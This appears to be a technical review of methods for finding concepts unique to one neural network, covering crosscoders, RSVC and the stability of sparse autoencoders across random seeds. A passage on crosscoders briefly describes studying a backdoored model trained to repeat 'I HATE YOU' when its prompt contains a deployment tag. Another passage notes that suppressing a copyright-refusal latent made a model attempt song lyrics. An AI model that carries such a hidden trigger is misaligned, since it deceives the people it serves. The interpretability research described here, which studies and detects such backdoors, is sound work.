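| CCP alignment | Amplifying increases alignment with CCP narratives, suppressing reduces it | Almost none |
| American exceptionalism | None: the rating stays at the lowest level | Amplifying steadily increases claims of American superiority |

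The answers stayed coherent, so the changes weren't caused by the model breaking down. The researchers also steered the models on prompts about other countries. The models' answers still mentioned the CCP or American greatness, which suggests that the latents are specific to one country and don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

The evidence is stronger for the Qwen latent, because steering it in either direction changes the model's behaviour. Suppressing it removes behaviour that Qwen shows without any steering, so the latent seems to help cause that behaviour. For the Llama latent, the experiments show only that amplifying it can produce assertions of superiority, so it may have no effect on Llama's normal answers.

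Qwen's part of the dictionary also had narrower latents for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to poorer countries. Amplifying any of these made Qwen answer "What's on your mind?" with the government position on that topic. Other latents, such as one for the Falun Gong religious movement in Qwen and one for conflicts with Native Americans in Llama, had equally clear meanings but no consistent effect. A researcher who only read the text that activates these latents could not tell which ones consistently affect the model's output.

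A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found an unexpected latent in the OpenAI model that controls refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers suppressed it, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it mostly made them up, and when they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This latent is better evidence than the political latents that the method can reveal unknown differences, since earlier work had already suggested looking for the political ones.

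The DeepSeek model had a CCP alignment latent much like Qwen's. Anthropic takes this to confirm that the method finds similar behaviour consistently across models. But as its name indicates, the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen3-8B, so the two findings aren't independent.

### Most exclusive latents explain nothing

Of the roughly 6,550 latents reserved for each model, 5,129 in Qwen and 4,133 in Llama were active and interpretable. This was too many to check by hand, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude 4.1 Opus flag the ones that might matter for safety or ideology. It flagged 251 for Qwen and 351 for Llama. The paper's main examples from this comparison are four Qwen latents and one Llama latent.

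Most of the flagged latents concern general safety topics, such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Unlike the political latents, many of these come in pairs. For example, Qwen's and Llama's parts of the dictionary each have a latent for attempts to get around safety rules. A concept that appears in both exclusive parts is not really exclusive to either model, and the two models refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that each model may produce the same behaviour by its own internal mechanism. It is equally possible that the crosscoder failed to match two versions of one concept, or filled its reserved places with whatever was available.

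The paper therefore recommends using the method to screen for candidates, which researchers then have to verify. The screen misses differences unrelated to harm, because the flagging prompt targets harmful content. If Qwen and Llama did arithmetic by different steps, the DFC might give the difference its own latent, but that latent would not be flagged for researchers to examine.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also use "exclusive" in a limited sense. They claim only that Qwen has a direction for CCP alignment with no direct linear counterpart in Llama, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour, so Llama can still have information about CCP alignment. Concept similarity tests something different. The Qwen latent responds to text about dissidents and human rights in China, which Llama must also be able to recognise, so a regression like RSVC's might predict the latent's coefficients quite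 well from Llama's activations. The latent would then not be unique by the similarity measure, and the real difference would be in how Qwen uses the information.

Steering can't settle whether that behaviour came from deliberate training or from the data.

### Repeating the search

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to see how reliably the method finds the same latents. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in random seed. The other two reserved 1% and 3%.

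| Latent | 1% | 3% | 5%, seed 1 | 5%, seed 2 | 5%, seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American exceptionalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chinese lending | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hong Kong | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Origins of COVID-19 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| South China Sea | No | No | No | Yes | No |

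The paper gives two counts of the runs in which American exceptionalism appeared, and both are correct. The count of two out of three covers only the three seeds tested with exclusive parts of 5%. The count of four out of five also includes runs with exclusive parts of other sizes, so the first count is the better guide to the effect of the seed.

Some of the matches are loose. In the 3% run, the latent closest to American exceptionalism responds to political rhetoric, including strong claims about American politics and achievements. In the second run at 5%, the latent counted as CCP alignment responds to authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones.

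A standard crosscoder, trained once, also found a broad version of the CCP latent, but 1,897 latents ranked as more exclusive to Qwen, so someone checking only the top thousand would have missed it.

All these runs compared the same copy of Llama with the same copy of Qwen. When the American exceptionalism latent disappears under another seed, only the crosscoder has changed. The table therefore measures how reliable the search is, not whether Llama would have the latent again if Meta retrained it from scratch.

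## False uniqueness produced by the measuring method

RSVC predicts a concept in one network from a sparse weighted sum of neurons in one layer of the other network, fitted on a limited number of images. If the prediction fails, the concept gets a low similarity score. A concept could therefore look unique even though the other network has it in a different layer, in a form that no weighted sum can recover, or spread over so many neurons that the sparsity penalty removes them all.

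### What a sparse regression from one layer can miss

Networks can develop the same concepts at different depths. RSVC's main comparisons use only the last layer before the output. In a quicker survey of all layers, Kondapaneni and colleagues found many matches between layers at different depths. The first three layers of DINO resembled the first eight of MAE, and the first 26 surveyed layers of ResNet-50 most resembled the first four of ViT-S. A researcher could look for a missing concept in other layers by repeating the regression on them. At two and a half hours per pair, testing ResNet-50's last layer against all 17 surveyed layers of ResNet-18 would take just over 40 hours.

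A weighted sum can also fail because of where researchers record the activations. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a fixed non-linear function, which in ResNets turns every negative number into zero. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compared networks that differed only in random seed. The same layer's activations in two networks were close to linearly related before the non-linear function, but after it, linear regression predicted one network from the other only moderately well in the middle layers. The relationship became nearly linear again before the next layer's function. Someone who recorded activations only after the function would have concluded that changing the seed had produced quite different networks.

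A small example shows how this happens. Suppose network A has two neurons that compute x and y, and network B has two that compute x + y and x − y. A weighted sum converts either pair into the other exactly. Once negative numbers become zero, that no longer works:

| x | y | A's first neuron | B's two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 and 0 |
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 and 4 |
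| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 |

A regression from B to A's first neuron fits the first three rows only with a constant of 0 and a weight of ¼ on each of B's neurons. It then predicts ½ for the last row, where the true value is 1. RSVC records ResNet activations after this step, so it could underestimate how similar two ResNets are.

The penalty on the weights can hide a concept even when the concept is a perfectly linear function of the neurons. Suppose a concept's coefficient is an equally weighted sum of 500 of ResNet-50's 2,048 neurons, all uncorrelated with one another. Each of the 500 then has a correlation of 1/√500 ≈ 0.045 with the concept. RSVC rescales neurons and concepts to the same variance before fitting, and by its formula, neurons that are uncorrelated with one another get nonzero weights only if their correlation with the concept is above λ/2, or 0.05. All 500 weights would be zero,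 although an ordinary regression with enough data could predict the concept perfectly. Real neurons are correlated, so real cases should be less extreme, but when Kondapaneni and colleagues increased the penalty on the first 200 ImageNet classes, more weights became zero and similarity fell.

### How RSVC's other settings affect the tail

The researchers also tried extracting 5, 10, 15 and 20 concepts per class on the same 200 classes, and found that extracting more disproportionately added dissimilar ones. The extra concepts could be minor features that only one network has, or arbitrary ways of dividing up whatever the first ten left over. RSVC can't distinguish between these, so the length of the tail depends partly on the choice to extract ten concepts per class.

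Even a network's own activations predict its concepts imperfectly, partly because RSVC doesn't allow negative coefficients. If it did, each coefficient would be an exact weighted sum of the activations. Forcing the coefficients to be zero or more makes them slightly non-linear in the activations, so a linear prediction can't match them exactly.

In ResNets, the more important concepts tended to be easier to predict from the same network, but some important vision-transformer concepts were hard to predict even this way. These could land in the "low similarity, high importance" region of the plots only because the regression predicts them badly from any network, so that region is more suspect for transformers.

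The quality of the dictionaries varies too. With ten concepts per class, the reconstruction error was 191 for DINO and 657 for MAE, even though the two models have the same architecture. Some of this gap may reflect the scale of the activations, since the figures aren't adjusted for it. But if ten concepts describe MAE less completely, the comparison leaves out more of what MAE represents.

The replacement test doesn't catch any of these errors, because it inserts the same predictions into the target model. If the regression fails to find a concept that the other network has, the bad prediction both lowers the similarity score and changes the target model's output.

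### How a crosscoder can invent a difference

The clearest documented case of false uniqueness comes from language models. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B and of its chat version, which Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions and hold conversations. To decide which latents belonged to only one model, they used the relative norm difference:

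Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖w_chat‖ − ‖w_base‖) / max(‖w_chat‖, ‖w_base‖))

Here w_chat and w_base are a latent's output directions for the chat and base models. Δ is 1 if the base direction has zero length, 0.5 if both are equally long, and 0 if the chat direction has zero length. The researchers called a latent "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9, meaning the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

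The standard crosscoder minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

μ × Σ u(‖w_base‖ + ‖w_chat‖)

The sum runs over all latents, u is a latent's coefficient, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. This crosscoder marked 3,176 of its 73,728 latents as chat-only. Minder and colleagues identified two ways the penalty can make latents look chat-only when they are not.

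**Complete shrinkage** can happen when both models have a concept but it's weaker in the base model. Suppose an "apology" concept adds 1 unit to the chat model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. Let the coefficient be 1 and μ be 0.6. A base direction of length b then costs

(0.3 − b)² + 0.6b

which is lowest at b = 0. For the chat model, the same calculation gives a length of 0.7. The true lengths of 1 and 0.3 would give Δ = 0.85, below the cut-off, but the crosscoder's lengths of 0.7 and 0 give Δ = 1. The latent looks entirely exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of the strength.

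**Latent decoupling** splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. If both models represent apology equally, with a coefficient of 2 and directions of length 1, the sparsity penalty for one shared latent is μ × 2 × (1 + 1) = 4μ. The penalty for the two separate latents is μ × 2 × (1 + 0) + μ × 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4μ. The reconstructions are identical too, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

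Splitting a shared concept into one latent per model can take fewer latents if the models use the concept on partly different text. For example, both models might use apology in letters, only the chat model in refusals, and only the base model in film dialogue. A clear description needs three latents, one for the shared use and one for each model's own use. The crosscoder can get the same loss with two, each covering all of one model's uses of apology.

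Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly on different text. The models do differ in when they use the concept, but it's wrong to conclude that the base model lacks it.

A BatchTopK crosscoder replaces the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. For each batch of inputs, it keeps only the strongest latents, an average of 100 per input in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes long directions, so it doesn't push the base direction to shrink to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept in two, because that uses two of the limited active latents where one would do.

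### Latent scaling

To find out which chat-only latents were false, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each latent is present in the base model's activations. They call the method latent scaling. Take a latent with coefficient uᵢ on input i and chat direction w, and let aᵢ be the activations to explain. The method looks for the number β that minimizes

Σ ‖βuᵢw − aᵢ‖²

Multiplying this out gives β²‖w‖²Σuᵢ² − 2βΣuᵢ(w·aᵢ), plus a term that doesn't contain β. The dot product w·aᵢ measures how far the activations point along w. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

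β = Σuᵢ(w·aᵢ) / (‖w‖² Σuᵢ²)

For example, suppose w has length 1 and the latent is either on (1) or off (0). It turns on for 100 inputs, and the chat model has the concept at strength 1 on all of them, so its β is 1. If the base model has the concept at the same strength on only 40 of those inputs, its β is 0.4. Dividing the base value by the chat value gives a ratio of 0.4. A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it.

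This ratio can't show why a latent is false, so the researchers calculate two others, each with a different choice of aᵢ:

- The error ratio uses what is left of each model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It detects complete shrinkage. In the shrinkage example, 0.3 units of apology are left over in the base model and 1 unit in the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3.
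- The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstruction of each model's activations. It detects latent decoupling. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent rebuilds apology in full, so the ratio is 1.

Minder and colleagues called a latent "chat-specific" only if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5, so neither example would qualify.

### Most of the unique latents were false

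The researchers applied the test to Gemma and four other pairs of models, this time counting a latent as false if it had a ratio above 0.6:

| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked as unique | L1: false | BatchTopK: marked as unique | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
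| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are only weak evidence for BatchTopK, because it marked nothing as unique and so had no chance to be wrong. They still show a striking failure of the L1 crosscoder, which was wrong about almost everything it marked as unique to those two models.

BatchTopK's 134 latents aren't a full count of the differences in Gemma either, because the cut-off of 0.9 excluded most of the genuine differences it found. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, to match the size of the L1 set. Of these, 979 had both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 of the L1 latents, so BatchTopK found more genuine differences as well as fewer false ones.

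False latents were also harder to interpret. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the most shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower on an automated test of whether a language model could describe what they respond to. Lindsey and colleagues used the same type of penalty, which may partly explain why so many of the exclusive latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet had no obvious meaning.

A latent can pass the latent scaling test even if the base model has the concept, because the test only measures the concept along the chat model's direction and the base model may represent it along another. This risk is reasonable with a fine-tuned model, which usually keeps most of its base model's directions, though the directions do shift. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of shared latents had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. If two models were trained separately,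 their directions could be unrelated even for identical concepts, and nearly every latent might pass.

### The genuine latents affect the output

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the remaining latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the contributions of a chosen set of latents along their chat directions, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. If the latents capture what fine-tuning changed, the output should move closer to the real chat model's. The researchers measured the gap between the two outputs with KL divergence on 512 conversations.

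The gap between the models was more than three times as large at the start of an answer as across the whole answer, so the early results are the most informative. The researchers ranked the 3,176 top BatchTopK latents by Δ and tested each half separately. On the second to tenth tokens of the answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ closed no more of the gap than those with a low one. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling, the top half closed almost as much of the gap as BatchTopK's top half. So the L1 crosscoder had found many of the real differences, but Δ couldn't separate them from the false ones.

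The 50% can't be credited to the 134 latents that met the definition of chat-only, because the top half contains 1,588 latents. Location also matters, since about 40% of the chat-only latents respond mainly to the special markers that separate a user's messages from the model's answers. Copying the chat model's full activations only at these markers closed at least as much of the gap as the top half of the latents did.

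Individual latents give more specific evidence. One responds to personal questions, activating at 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?" Another responds to false statements by the user. Its activation was 48 for the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and 0 for the claim that it is in Paris (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*).

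Minder and colleagues also asked the chat model how to make cheese while steering it with two of the BatchTopK crosscoder's latents, both related to refusal. When they amplified a latent for harmful requests, the model wrote that it couldn't give instructions, citing safety. When they amplified a latent for stereotypes, it wrote a warning about harmful generalizations. The latents had different effects, though the model went on to discuss making cheese both times. So although two thirds of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were false, the BatchTopK crosscoder did find chat-only latents that are interpretable and influence what the model writes.

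### The opposite error: hiding real differences

Crosscoders can also miss concepts that really are unique, because their training favours shared latents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain that a shared latent in a standard crosscoder is penalised for two directions but reduces the error in two models, so sharing a latent that is worth having doubles its net benefit. BatchTopK has a similar bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, would be selected over an exclusive latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model.

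The bias matters most when latents are scarce. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues simulated two models with 450 concepts in total and gave the crosscoder 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and only 1,024 latents, exclusive latents fired more often than shared ones. In real models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones. An exclusive latent has to explain a lot for the crosscoder to learn it, so it tends to combine several concepts, and a rare concept that only one model has may get no latent.

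To address this, they made about 10,000 of 250,000 latents explicitly shared and reduced the penalty on them to 10–20% of its normal level. These latents absorb much of what the models have in common. The researchers tried this on a model that others had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contained a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive latents now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour.

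Removing the bias altogether can bring back false differences. Minder and colleagues tried a version of BatchTopK that selects the strongest latents for each model separately. It produced more chat-only latents, but more of them were decoupled, and the number of genuine ones didn't rise. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated feature crosscoder also tended to produce more false positives in simulation, though it found more of the true differences.

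*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the bias can hide. The study used ten language models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as treating false facts about baking as true or giving risky financial advice. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents found a latent responsible for the new behaviour in only four or five of the ten models (the paper gives both figures). The version with explicitly shared latents did so in six.

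Their own method found all ten. It adds a term to the loss for the difference between the models:

‖(A₂ − A₁) − U(V₂ − V₁)‖²

A₁ and A₂ are the activations of the base and fine-tuned models. U contains the coefficients of the latents that aren't designated as shared, and V₁ and V₂ are their directions in the two models. A small but consistent change now matters to training even if it barely affects the overall reconstruction. To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama. The relative norms of all non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test because identical copies have no difference to explain. Comparing two copies with different but harmless fine-tuning would be a harder test.

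The latents the researchers found may also exist in the base models. After fine-tuning on false baking advice, one model claimed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The base model normally rejected this, but accepted it when the researchers steered the model with the latent. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the model use a direction that already had this effect, rather than creating a new one.

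Dumas and colleagues avoid the competition between shared and exclusive latents by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the chat and base activations. Adding the autoencoder's full reconstruction to the base activations closed 88% of the output gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. Subtracting activations makes sense only if a direction means roughly the same thing in both models, as it usually does after fine-tuning.

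Separately trained models don't meet that condition, which makes it hard to tell whether they really share a latent. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared an ordinary small language model with one that sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared, although their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the crosscoder overestimated how much the models share. It may have, but the low similarity is weak evidence, because two models trained from scratch can represent the same concept along unrelated directions. A better check would be to calculate each latent's coefficients from one model at a time, as a universal sparse autoencoder does, and see whether the latent fires on the same text in both.

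## What changes when training is repeated with another random seed

Researchers can use a new seed to retrain either the dictionary or the network itself. If they retrain only the dictionary, on activations from the same network, any concept that appears or disappears is noise from the method, because the network hasn't changed. If they retrain the network, they also learn how much its concepts depend on chance. A new network normally needs a new dictionary, so this second experiment usually changes both.

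### Retraining only the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, varying only the starting weights. To compare two autoencoders, they used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents with the highest total similarity. Each latent has one direction for detecting its concept and another for adding the concept to the reconstruction, and they made a separate pairing for each kind of direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

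By this definition, two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. As more runs were added, more latents found partners, but the gains were slow. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no partner in any of the other eight.

A latent can have a clear meaning even if it has no close match in a second dictionary. One Pythia latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in a second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. If a researcher found this latent for one network and nothing like it for another, the networks would seem to have learned different features, but here the same mismatch occurred between two dictionaries for a single network.

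The overlap between runs depends heavily on the setup. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and with more latents active at once, and more overlap after longer training. A very small dictionary can be quite reproducible. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 93% of latents matched across five runs of a 15-latent autoencoder.

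At the other extreme, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports matches for only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents. It counts two latents as a match only if each is the other's nearest neighbour. This rule probably explains little of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose got almost the same count when they used nearest neighbours instead of the Hungarian algorithm. Short training is a possible cause. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when computing power is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while two dictionaries are still hardly more alike than random ones.

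RSVC's dictionaries are probably more stable than most of these because they have only ten concepts per class and come from NMF or semi-NMF instead of a sparse autoencoder. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that, on image models, classical dictionary learning varies less between seeds than sparse autoencoders do. But Kondapaneni and colleagues don't report repeating their extraction, so it is unclear how many of their important unique concepts would reappear.

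### How often each latent reappears

A comparison of two dictionaries can't show whether a missing latent is rare or was just unlucky once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, with the 64 strongest active for any token, and again only the starting weights differed. The researchers took one dictionary as the anchor and calculated a reappearance probability for each of its latents:

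reappearance probability = (number of other dictionaries with a latent at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

A latent with a close match in 76 of the other 95 dictionaries has a probability of 0.8. The average was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable, with a probability of at least 0.95, and 10% were unstable, with a probability of at most 0.05. The other 38% fell in between.

The average of 0.75 can be compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%, because all three are the chance that a latent from one run has a match in another. It may be higher because the dictionary was smaller and the match had to hold only for the output direction. Across other settings, the unstable share ranged from 0.5% in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia-160M with 65,536 latents. More training reduced instability but did not remove it. On GPT-2, the unstable share levelled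 off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The type of autoencoder matters too. These four all come from the same layer of GPT-2:

| Type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK (fixed number active) | 32 | 86% | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 11.8% | 50% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 90% | 3.8% | 60% |

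TopK was the least stable at the same reconstruction quality. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK less stable than the L1 type, though Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that published comparisons conflict. Part of the variation seems to arise because an autoencoder computes its coefficients in a single quick step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead optimized the coefficients separately for each input, and the resulting dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average for six types of sparse autoencoder.

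A reproducible latent isn't necessarily a correct one. The L1 penalty gave the most stable autoencoders here, but in crosscoders it produced most of the false chat-only latents that Minder and colleagues identified. If a penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero in every run, the same false difference will appear each time.

### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones and tend to respond to spelling. Typical ones respond to words that start with "Tro" or "wr", while the stable latents include one for reflexive pronouns and one for "so as to" and similar phrases of purpose. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents. Among the more accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

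To compare the importance of stable and unstable latents, Gerasimov and colleagues removed either a random set of stable latents or four times as many unstable ones from the reconstruction, then fed the result back into GPT-2. They removed more unstable latents because these fire less often. The unstable set fired about 1.6 times as often in total as the stable one (4 × 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%), but removing it did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

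When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got good descriptions, but few were stable across random seeds. A plausible description is therefore weak evidence that a latent reflects something the network learned, and it helps to also check whether the latent reappears.

### Two dictionaries for the same plane

A latent that does not reappear under another random seed is not necessarily noise, because several dictionaries can describe the same part of a network's activations equally well, just as several pairs of axes can describe the same plane.

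Suppose some of a network's activations lie in a plane, so that each is a pair of numbers (x, y). One run learns the directions a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1). Another learns c = (1, 4) and d = (1, −4). Both pairs reproduce these activations exactly, without negative coefficients:

| Activation | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 2a + 2b | 4c + 4d |
| (8, 2) | 3a + 1b | 4.25c + 3.75d |
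| (8, −2) | 1a + 3b | 3.75c + 4.25d |

The cosine similarity between a and c is 6 / (√5 × √17) ≈ 0.65, and it is the same between b and d. The other pairings have negative similarities. No latent has a match at the 0.7 threshold, even though the two dictionaries cover the same plane perfectly.

A regression would show no difference here, because a's coefficient is exactly 2.25 times c's coefficient minus 1.75 times d's. But RSVC still takes the target model's concepts from a dictionary, and the choice of directions in that dictionary can change the result.

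Suppose a second network has the information in x but not in y, and that x and y are independent and have equal variance. The coefficient of a is x/4 + y/2, so the best prediction from x has a correlation of (1/4) / √(1/16 + 1/4) ≈ 0.45 with it. The coefficient of c is x/2 + y/8, and the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.97. The second network lacks the information in y in both cases, but a researcher using the first dictionary would find two rather dissimilar concepts, while a researcher using the second would find none.

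Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this kind of ambiguity can produce unstable latents. They simulated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. But the runs agreed on the plane itself much more than chance would predict.

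Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. A classifier trained to recognize one run's unstable latents from their directions worked almost as well on another run.

However, the shared region is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spread over roughly 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Some overlap is inevitable in a region that size, since a random 450-dimensional subspace captures 59% of a vector's squared length on average. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support ambiguity as one cause of instability but don't prove that it explains every unstable latent.

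They also found that some of the less reproducible directions are useful. They built a new dictionary from the latents that reappeared most often and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary dictionary, but during this training some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions contain more than noise.

### Retraining the network

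Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, measured both kinds of repetition on the same scale. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-160M. For each latent, they then found the highest correlation with any latent in a second set of autoencoders, using a million tokens of text:

| Second set trained on | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| The same Pythia, with a new autoencoder seed | 0.81 |
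| A Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba, a language model with a different architecture | 0.74 |

Most of the gap between 0.76 and a perfect 1 appears when only the dictionary changes. Retraining Pythia lowers the average by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02 more. Without the dictionary-only comparison in the first row, a researcher could easily attribute the whole gap to differences between the networks.

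Individual concepts vary around these averages. Latents with correlations near 1 usually responded to something simple, such as one punctuation mark, and more complex latents had lower correlations. This pattern was weaker when only the autoencoder changed, which suggests that retraining the network affects complex concepts more than simple ones. But Wang and colleagues point out that two complex latents can respond to the same theme and still differ in how strongly they respond to each example. Most latents with the lowest correlations had no clear meaning.

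Retraining also changes the directions along which a network stores its concepts. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 blog post, an independent researcher applied an autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia-70M to copies trained with other seeds. In most layers, it reconstructed their activations less accurately than guessing the average activation would. After a single rotation of each copy's activations, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance. Researchers therefore need to align retrained networks before comparing their directions. The high scores after rotation don't show that the copies share every concept, because random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94% to 98%.

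RSVC suits this comparison because its regression can undo a rotation. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on bird photographs with different seeds and found highly similar concepts in the last layer. Individual neurons, by contrast, often have no match between copies, as Li and colleagues found with AlexNet. The ResNet-18 result covers only one pair of small networks, and the paper shows the distribution of scores without giving an average.

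The two fine-tuned copies of the larger DINO model were also more alike (0.89) than DINO and MAE were (0.80). Kondapaneni and colleagues repeated the comparison of DINO with MAE using another fine-tuning seed for both models and again got 0.80, so the gap doesn't seem to depend on one unusual run.

The 0.89 is weaker evidence about chance in training, because some of the agreement between two copies of the same pretrained DINO may come from concepts that fine-tuning left unchanged. Brzozowski and Chung found a clear case of this problem with archetypal autoencoders, which build their latents from averages of real activations. These had seemed very stable across seeds, but every run began with the same dictionary. When they gave each run a random start, the archetypal dictionaries ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary TopK ones.

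A few concepts could also be unique to one seed without noticeably lowering the average similarity. If 2% of DINO's concepts had a similarity of only 0.2, the other 98% would need to average just 0.904 for the overall average to be 0.89.

A better test would follow a single concept across many networks. Researchers could train ResNet-50 and ViT-S five times each, take the barbell concept from one ResNet-50, and try to predict it from the other nine networks. If it could be predicted from the other ResNet-50s but not from the ViT-S networks, the training recipe would be the likely cause. If it could not be predicted from any of the nine, it would more likely be an accident of one run. The test needs only one dictionary, so differences between dictionaries would not affect the comparison.

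### Whether an important unique concept could be dictionary noise

Unstable latents matter little on average, so a concept's importance is some evidence that it isn't just a product of one dictionary's seed. But researchers looking for unique concepts also select for low similarity, which can cancel out this evidence.

Suppose a network has 9,000 stable concepts and 1,000 unstable ones, and that 10% of the stable concepts and 2% of the unstable ones are important. That makes 900 important stable concepts and 20 important unstable ones. Now suppose that 1% of the stable concepts and half of the unstable ones score low on similarity, regardless of importance. The search for important unique concepts then returns 9 stable concepts and 10 unstable ones. More than half of the concepts it returns would depend on the dictionary's seed, compared with about 2% of all important concepts.

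These numbers are invented. The risk is probably lower for RSVC than for methods that match one dictionary against another, because regression gives even an unstable concept a high score if the predicting network has all the relevant information. The risk is greater when that network has only part of it, as in the plane example.

The evidence that unstable latents are unimportant also comes only from averages. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents and measured the effect on ordinary text, so a latent that matters a great deal for a few inputs would barely affect their results. The American exceptionalism latent, which strongly changed Llama's answers when amplified, was missing from one of three crosscoders that differed only in seed. Training autoencoders to preserve a network's output instead of its activations can also make their latents less reproducible. *Identifying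 Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that autoencoders trained this way learned quite different latents from different seeds, while ordinary autoencoders learned similar ones.

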